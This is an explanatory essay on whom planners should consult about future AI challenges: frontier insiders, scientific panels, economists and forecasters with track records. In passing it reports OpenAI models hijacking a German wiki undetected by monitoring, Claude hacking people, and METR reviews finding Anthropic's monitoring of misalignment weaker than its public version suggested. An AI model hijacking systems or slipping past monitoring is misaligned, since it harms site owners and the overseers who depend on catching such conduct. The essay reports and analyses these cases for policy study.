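# Whom to consult for a roadmap of AI challenges: people near the frontier, established authorities and forecasters with good records

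## What a roadmap of AI challenges is and who can inform it

A roadmap of AI challenges is a list of the problems that people expect artificial intelligence to cause, each with a likely date, a probability, early signs and the time needed to prepare. A government, a charitable funder or a large institution such as a hospital system needs one, written or not, because preparations like passing a law or training specialists can take years. No planner has the staff to prepare for every predicted problem, so planners have to decide whose expectations to rely on.

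A roadmap of AI challenges could be informed by people close to the development of the most advanced AI, established authorities such as official panels and senior academics, and forecasters who have been right before. In 2023 the United States Senate's AI Insight Forums brought in technology executives and asked them what rules they could accept. Senator Bernie Sanders chose a different group for a private briefing on 16 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. He invited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent critic of where the field is heading; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has long argued for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated a breakout by OpenAI's models. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was scheduled to speak.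 The choice of speakers matters because they influence what legislators ask about next.

Forecasts also reach politicians outside hearings. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then rapidly becomes much more capable.

### What an entry contains

A roadmap entry has five parts: the challenge, a date range, a probability, early signs and the preparation time. Suppose the challenge is AI good enough to help someone with basic training in biology make a biological weapon. The date range covers the years in which such AI may first appear, and the probability is the chance that it appears in that range. An early sign might be a developer's decision to raise its own rating of the biological risk from its models. The preparation time is how long it takes to stockpile protective equipment and build a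 system for tracking new pathogens. Together, the date range and the preparation time show when work has to start. If the danger may arrive in 2031 and the defences take four years to build, work has to begin by 2027 to be sure of finishing in time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) offer a wide-ranging but incomplete roadmap. They expect that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably happen within a decade, and that decisions that would have come generations apart will come in quick succession. They call the most important of these developments "grand challenges". A development qualifies if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from immediate painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly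 moral and works together for the best outcome.

Their ten headings are AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, mechanisms that concentrate power, mechanisms that lock in values, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, epistemic disruption (changes in how well society reasons), abundance, and unknown unknowns.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's roadmap covers the challenges well but gives few dates or probabilities. They estimate timing only for the event behind all ten headings, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI outstrips human researchers and keeps improving fast. In March 2025 they thought this was more likely than not to happen this century and might well begin within a decade. They suggest an early sign common to the challenges, which is AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They also put some challenges in order. They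 reason that people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize it alone, because a takeover is easier with willing humans who already hold some power. Nanotechnology will probably come late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now.

Some preparation has to start early because treaties can take years to negotiate and replacing the leaders of a government or company is also slow. Some chances to act also expire long before the challenge arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The United States and China might each promise to share the benefits of superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) while neither knows who will build it first, but once one of them has built it, that country would have no incentive to sign.

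The most serious gap is the lack of a probability for each challenge. When Moorhouse (as finm) and MacAskill posted the paper on a forum (finm and MacAskill, 2025), a reader named Greg Colbourn, who put the chance of AI takeover at about 90%, objected that takeover outweighs everything else on the list. If humans lose control, most of the other challenges never come up. Moorhouse replied with an example in which a pessimist puts the chance of takeover at 60%, an optimist puts it at 1%, and both kinds of work are equally tractable and equally neglected. Work against takeover is then 60 times as important to the pessimist as to the optimist. Work on the other challenges matters only if takeover does not happen, so it is 40/99, or about 0.4, times as important to the pessimist. The two would therefore differ about 150-fold in how they weigh one kind of work against the other, even with the same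 list of challenges.

### Three sources that overlap

A *near-frontier expert* works at a leading AI company, or tests or closely studies its newest models from outside. An *insider* is a near-frontier expert who works at such a company and has access to its unpublished information. An *established authority* is a person or body that others trust because of office, mandate or academic standing, such as an official scientific panel, an economic institution or a much-cited professor. Forecasters earn attention through a good *track record*, which is all of their past predictions that anyone can check, including the wrong ones. The best known are *superforecasters*, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

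Many people belong to more than one group. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years 2022 to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later, and he had limited freedom to speculate in public while he worked there, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks him 41st of 413 in a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. He testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, and AI Futures Project published the testimony two days later. His colleague Eli Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities and ranks second on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's staff biographies. Cotra, one of Sanders's guests, came third in the 2025 survey, according to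 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

Academic and official authority also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a much-cited computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The governments at the Bletchley AI summit in Britain commissioned the series. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, and over 100 experts contributed. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for AI developers, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

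With people like these, a planner does better to ask what a claim is based on than which group the speaker belongs to. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, while his place in the survey comes from questions about 2025. Bengio's chairmanship is good evidence of his standing among scientists and governments, but it doesn't show whether his predictions about specific dates have been accurate.

### Noticing, dating and judging the response

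Advisers can contribute to a roadmap by noticing a challenge, estimating when it will arise, or judging how society will respond. An adviser who is good at one of these may not be good at the others.

Noticing means recognizing that a problem belongs on the list. People with inside access can miss problems, though their access should help. In 2026 OpenAI's models hijacked a German wiki for two months and no monitoring system caught them. Two outside researchers found the incident by searching the internet, as The Next Web reported. Forecasting surveys hardly test this ability, since respondents answer questions that somebody else thought of. Whoever is consulted, some challenges will be missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would still have missed many of the major challenges, which is why their last heading is "unknown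 unknowns".

Dating means estimating when a development will arrive and how likely it is. In one encouraging case, the median respondent to the 2025 survey expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to rise from 2% to 40% by the end of the year, and the score reached 40.7%.

The same respondents did much worse on society's response to AI. They overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. They also underestimated commercial demand, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the companies reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to a shortage of good data to extrapolate from. The survey would have helped a funder plan for progress in mathematics, but it would have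 misled a ministry that was counting on public concern to carry a new law.

### How forecasters keep score

Comparing advisers requires predictions that can turn out wrong. A *resolved question* is a forecasting question whose answer is now known under rules fixed in advance. A small example is Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, about a competition for AI systems. Under its rules, a tie that persisted would go to the option nearest the top of the list. The 23 forecasters gave OpenAI a 29% chance and "another organization" 28%, and "another organization" was correct.

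Timing matters as well as wording. The 2025 survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so later respondents could take the announcement into account. Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about eight in ten of them occur. A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, and calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

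The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Because the error is squared, exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. If an event really has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who says 95% to sound confident can expect about 0.18.

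Scores can also measure how well a group forecasts. An *aggregate forecast* combines several people's forecasts into one. The organisers of the 2025 survey used the median, while other methods give some forecasters more weight. Four of their questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of a particular risk from its models. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, so that question has no answer. The Brier scores for the other three can be calculated from the median forecasts.

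| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating for... | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (low to medium) | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy (low to medium) | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (medium to high) | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But three questions are far too few to rate anybody, because a single outcome can change the average so much. If OpenAI had left the third rating alone, that forecast would have scored 0.09 and the average would have been 0.12. All three questions also depended on decisions inside one company.

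### Where the positions part

People who prefer one source to another usually disagree about at least one of three questions.

People who work near the frontier may know what the next model can do before the public does, which could make their forecasts more accurate. But their employers have a stake in what they predict, and they may face limits on what they can say publicly, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI.

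Past accuracy may not predict future accuracy. With 421 respondents in the survey, some could have finished near the top by luck. Skilled forecasters might also do worse when the questions change, for instance from test scores to legislation.

Accuracy on short-run questions may not indicate good judgement about long-run risk. The survey asked respondents when they expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected them by 2030 did about as well on the one-year questions as those who expected them later. Epoch AI's explanation is that forecasters can disagree about how much can be learned from benchmark scores about progress towards such machines. Lifland, whose median date for artificial general intelligence was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for a wait of several decades, disagree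 about this, so both could forecast next year's scores correctly and still be decades apart on when the machines will arrive.

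## The case for people close to frontier development

People who build or test the newest AI models learn what those models can do before almost anyone else, and many of them do little other work. This gives them two separate advantages, private information and immersion. Private information, such as the test scores of an unreleased model, reaches only insiders and the few outsiders a company lets in. Immersion is long daily contact with the technology and its makers, which anyone with enough time and the right acquaintances can have. A planner can hire someone who has this experience more easily than they can get private information.

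### What people near the frontier can see

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, had an unusually close look inside Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company, studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

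Outsiders who follow product launches see only the models that companies choose to release. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also had test scores for unreleased models and the dates when most of Anthropic's staff got access to models, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a one-time jump. That difference affects the dates on a roadmap. If a capability was four years away at the old pace, a one-time jump worth six months of progress brings it to three and a half years, while a lasting doubling of the pace brings it to two.

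Figures on training compute help to explain why progress has sped up. If models improve faster only because a company's spending on compute is growing faster, the money or the chips may run out. METR had Anthropic's figures and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Acceleration that comes from AI could lead to further acceleration. Insiders who know the plans for the next training run can look further ahead, because they know roughly when to expect a bigger model.

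People who use the newest tools every day notice changes that benchmarks miss. One Anthropic researcher told METR that AI had led staff to test many more ideas. Setting up a single experiment could previously take a day or two, so they skipped some. But users can also misjudge how much the tools help. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

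Working on AI full time helps mostly because it immerses people in the field. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes researchers at AI companies who study their rivals' papers, risk reports and system cards (the documents that companies publish with new models) to learn how others handle practical problems. Anyone can read these documents, but few government advisers have the time to read them all or the background to notice what a company has left out.

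Outside testers get some private information, but less than employees do. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had far more information than the public, though still far less than an employee. It received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten business days of access to the model.

Even after its longer stay at Anthropic, METR had a wide range of estimates. Its main measure, a composite of many benchmark scores, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

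### How far ahead insiders are

In *How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Buck tries to estimate the value of inside information. Buck guesses that for someone trying to make AI go well, working at a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with access to all its private information, would be as useful as a crystal ball showing everything Buck would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer, though nobody has run a proper survey.

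The 2.5-month figure compares usefulness, so it does not mean that company secrets come out after that long. Buck constantly talks to researchers at frontier companies and hears the industry's rumours, so the figure measures how much private information adds for someone already immersed in the field. An official with no such contacts is further behind, but could partly catch up by hiring somebody like Buck.

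Buck thinks employees' most important advantage is in safety work. They know much more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and how the companies respond. For example, outsiders know very little about how frontier companies do "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of trouble and whether they are likely to decide well under pressure. Buck ranks early knowledge of what new models can do second, and technical secrets about algorithms and model designs last, partly because open-weight models are not far behind and people can learn much from them about how developers train such systems.

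Employees know much less about rival companies. They have to wait for news as outsiders do, although some companies are good at tracking rumours. DeepSeek's V3 model, from China, was much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies. Cotra explains that researchers find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's work mainly from what their companies publish. An outside evaluator can have a broader view. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

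Companies also keep secrets from their own staff. Buck estimates that technical employees are more than halfway from knowing what a well-connected outsider knows to knowing what the chief executive knows. A planner who consults one engineer therefore gets only part of what the company knows.

How long AI companies keep new models secret has varied a lot. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1 secret for about ten months. That model reasons at length before answering and was much better than its predecessors in some areas. By contrast, Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after its staff began using the model, though it did not release the model. Buck attributes the shorter delays to competition, since a company that holds back a leading model now risks losing its lead.

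Buck expects the advantage to shrink for a while and then perhaps grow much larger. If a company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, the company will be under less pressure to release its best models and can keep them for its own research. In a sign of this, Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July 2026, the date covered by its *Risk Report* (2026), was one it used only internally. A lead of 2.5 months also represents more progress when the pace is faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, 2.5 months now bring as much progress as five months did before.

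A ten-week lead hardly changes a date range several years wide. Someone preparing for a danger expected around 2031 gains little from learning in January what everyone will know by mid-March. The lead is more useful for early signs, because a planner who has agreed to act when a particular sign appears would gain ten weeks to prepare. The extra time would help with some preparations, such as warning hospitals or fixing vulnerable software.

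### When unpublished evidence changed an assessor's view

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how private evidence can change an assessment. In one section, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning AI acting on goals its developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

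A reader of the public version could have reached the same overall verdict but drawn the wrong lesson for a roadmap. The risk may stay low as models improve if good monitoring is keeping it low, but if the reason is limited capability, it will rise with the next few generations unless the safeguards improve too.

The same thing happened with the report's section on AI that automates research. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but an overall speedup of more than twofold still seemed plausible to the company. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks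 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Private evidence can also be poor. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Similarly,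 METR read the unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but weeks of public use without a major incident also raised its confidence.

### Money and secrecy

The most obvious objection to relying on insiders is that they have money at stake. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. Once a company is public, its employees' forecasts can affect the price of shares that many of them own. Investors pay more for a company if they expect its technology to advance quickly, while legislators who expect a disaster may restrict what it can sell. Employees with shares therefore have a reason to predict rapid progress and play down harm. They also have a career reason to avoid pessimistic forecasts, since few people get promoted for predicting that their employer's product will stall or cause a catastrophe.

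Anthropic's defenders reply that the company has repeatedly acted against its commercial interest. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange on this between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies. Calvin listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the end of the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show its models were safe enough. Amodei answered by listing costly choices, including strict filters against biological misuse, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

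When executives make sacrifices consistent with their warnings, that is good evidence that they believe the warnings. It is weaker evidence that the warnings are accurate, because people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief. Insider forecasts are most useful to a planner when they go against the speaker's interest. A company's reassurance about its own product deserves more checking, as the softened wording of Anthropic's August report illustrates.

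Confidentiality may also prevent honest insiders from explaining their forecasts. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about AI R&D acceleration at the company but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's reason, which was that the details could help other developers speed up. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it.

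Outside evaluators are a partial answer, since they can examine the secrets and report their conclusions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is not independent enough for this. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify auditors with such ties, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

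METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it caught the miscounted survey answer. But published criticism doesn't show whether an evaluator held other criticism back. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. When METR cannot publish the evidence, a planner should treat its conclusion as an informed opinion with a wide margin of error.

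### Who chooses to work on AI

People who expect AI to have large effects are more likely to make a career of it, so a survey of AI researchers may find high expectations whether or not they are justified. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on an online forum, makes the general argument with an example from philosophy. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. The specialists know the arguments best, but many of them probably chose the subject because they already believed in God.

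The argument works even if every expert is perfectly rational and starts with the same assumptions. It requires only that people come across different evidence, that they choose a field partly by how much important knowledge they expect to gain, and that the field looks more worthwhile to those who accept its premises. Suppose 100 equally able researchers estimate how likely AI is to transform the economy within twenty years. Half happen to see encouraging evidence and say 60%, and the other half say 20%, so the average is 40%. If only those who say 60% go to work on AI, the average in a survey of the field will be 60%.

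The same arithmetic applies to the sceptics. The researchers who stayed out average 20%, which is as far below the whole group's average as the specialists are above it. A planner who discounts insiders because of selection, then relies on someone who examined AI and rejected it as a career, is still relying on a selected opinion. A sceptic who has built a public reputation on doubt also risks that reputation by changing sides.

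However, most people outside AI never considered working in it. A labour economist or a cardiologist usually chose their profession for reasons unrelated to AI, so this kind of selection hardly affects their opinions. They have also seen less of the evidence than insiders, who keep receiving it after they join and can use it to correct a mistaken first impression. Someone who dismissed the field years ago may have stopped looking.

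A commenter on the essay objected that rational people who know one another's opinions should end up agreeing, whatever evidence each of them saw first. This follows from Aumann's agreement theorem, which assumes they start with the same prior beliefs. The author replied that full agreement would also require researchers to share every belief faster than they form new ones. Company secrecy makes that even less realistic in AI, since insiders are often not allowed to tell outsiders what changed their minds.

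Selection can also bias forecasts in more than one direction. People who expect AI to be powerful may apply for a job building it if they think it will be manageable, but refuse if they expect disaster. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are hard but solvable with its methods. If such people are the most likely to join, the company's staff will tend to expect fast progress and be fairly confident about safety. A planner who discounted all their forecasts as too dramatic would then correct the safety forecasts in the wrong direction.

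Asking people what they have learned since they joined avoids much of this difficulty, because selection at entry affects their starting opinions more than their later changes of mind. Buck reports that some company employees moderately changed their views on misalignment after learning how their employers train models and deal with problems. Others said the private information made little difference.

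### Shared assumptions and other people's subjects

Insiders read the same documents and talk to one another, so ten people who give the same forecast may have got it from one respected colleague. They can also all miss the same thing. According to Buck, the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised everybody, including the people who had worked on it. They knew the model well but did not predict how the public would react.

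People with similar information do not always agree, though. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of their faster progress came from AI, and METR's team did not agree unanimously that the pace had doubled. Such disagreement helps a planner see which conclusions depend on judgement. A planner can find it by questioning people from several companies separately, before they have heard one another's answers.

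Knowing what a model can do also doesn't mean knowing what society will do with it. METR's estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be checked, and much paid work is less clearly defined. Insiders have also misjudged law and politics. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. It also sent a letter about incidents in which Claude had hacked people, and later walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled both better.

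Even so, economists and lawyers need to know how AI will develop. An economist estimating how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs by 2030 has to start from some view of what AI will be able to do by then, and people near the frontier are well placed to supply one. But they have no special knowledge of how quickly small firms change their software, or whether a tax authority will accept accounts that no human has checked.

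## The case for established authorities

A planner who wants to know how fast small firms change their software, or how tax authorities treat automated accounts, would normally ask an economist or a public body. The established authorities on AI include two international scientific panels, economic institutions such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), national academies and leading economists. They often contribute to one another's work. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) draws on scenarios of AI progress from the OECD, comments from Britain's Royal Society and advice from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics.

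Established authorities know more than AI companies about law, labour markets and public administration, and governments are more willing to act on their advice. But they are slow and seldom put numbers on what they expect.

### How two panels choose members and agree on a text

A team of more than 30 writers under Bengio drafts the Safety Report. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel to give technical feedback. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and the team then sends a combined draft to companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the advisory panel. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to adopt.

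Governments can therefore object to a sentence but cannot remove it. They have more power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line. Under the Safety Report's procedures, written when it was called the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, contributors should work towards consensus and explain where and why experts disagree. If contributors still differ, the report can include dissenting views.

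The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. According to the United Nations, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026. The choice was partly political. Delegates voted on the list as a whole, which Mexico's representative regretted, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes another delegate who saw a potential conflict of interest.

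Members of the UN panel serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They sorted the evidence into seven domains, from AI science to child safety, and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their terms began. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus", meaning that members generally agree with its findings but need not endorse every point. As with the Safety Report, the members had full discretion over its content.

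### Breadth, review and legitimacy

Most challenges on a roadmap, like the spread of AI bookkeeping, involve several subjects. The 2026 Safety Report had among its writers Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects institutions to slow AI's effects. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of disaster, and Acemoglu, who expects small economic effects. People with such different expectations have good reason to look for flaws in one another's claims, perhaps more than colleagues at one AI company do.

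Review can also catch plain mistakes. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the 2026 edition, as did independent groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their comments let the writers correct technical details without giving the companies control of the text. Similar review might well have caught Anthropic's miscounted survey answer before publication.

Most of the Safety Report's writers work at universities and research institutes, so they have less to gain from a particular forecast than insiders who own shares in their employer. But established authorities have interests too. The UN panel has members from the private sector, according to the United Nations Information Center. Professors and officials also have reputations to protect, and a false alarm that colleagues had rejected damages a reputation more than an error everybody made.

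Legitimacy doesn't make a forecast more accurate, but it matters whenever preparing for a challenge requires other people's consent. A minister who wants a treaty on AI has to persuade governments that may distrust American companies, and most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. A forecast that no government trusts will not produce a treaty, even if it is accurate. The UN panel includes two members each from the United States and China, and its preliminary report went to all governments before their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), expert consensus has become a critical part of international cooperation on new technologies.

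### Why institutions may set the pace

Knowledge of institutions is especially valuable if institutions determine how quickly AI changes society, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what the models can do. All three also worked on the 2026 Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and the others as writers.

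In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Even if AI cut discovery time to zero, the drug would still take eight years. Someone who knew only how good the AI was would badly misjudge when the drug would be ready.

Kapoor and colleagues call such bottlenecks the starting point of the analysis. They then ask whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing, and how regulators might change their procedures. A planner would need to put these questions to people who run trials or approve drugs. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and "normal".

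The argument is strongest for changes that need many people's cooperation, such as hospitals buying AI systems or courts accepting AI-written evidence. It is much weaker for harm that a few people can cause without permission. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for a regulator or retrain a workforce. An AI company can also start using its own new model immediately, so outside institutions do little to slow the use of AI in AI research.

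Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues have a stake in the question too, since their essay announces a new research organisation built around this view.

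### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what AI would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

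Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Under rapid progress, AI outperforms humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Respondents also forecast economic figures, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario. The table gives each group's median forecasts of annual economic growth and of labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

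| Group | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists' forecast for rapid progress implies large changes, but the United States has seen similar levels of growth and participation before. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to trends such as an ageing population. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% annual growth for the late 2020s was higher than eight of nine forecasts from other bodies. The eight included forecasts from the IMF, the OECD and the Congressional Budget Office, which were all between 1.9%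 and 2.1%.

The economists' most common explanation for why impressive AI would raise growth so little was that new technology takes a long time to spread. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to make economies measurably more productive. Some also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips.

The respondents disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Inside information from an AI company could help settle the timing, but would not resolve most of the disagreement.

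The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calls the economists it surveyed "leading economists", but only two came from the study's category of well-known economists, which includes Nobel laureates. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this had little effect on the results, but it could not correct for unmeasured differences in belief between the economists who responded and those invited.

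Parts of the survey have also dated quickly. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By July 2026, the UN panel expected that AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if the trend continued. The same month, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that economists expected near-term effects from AI, and described an open letter calling for action on possible economic disruption.

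Choosing a different economist can also change the answer a great deal. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The difference between the two measures is far too small to account for the gap.

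### How old the evidence is

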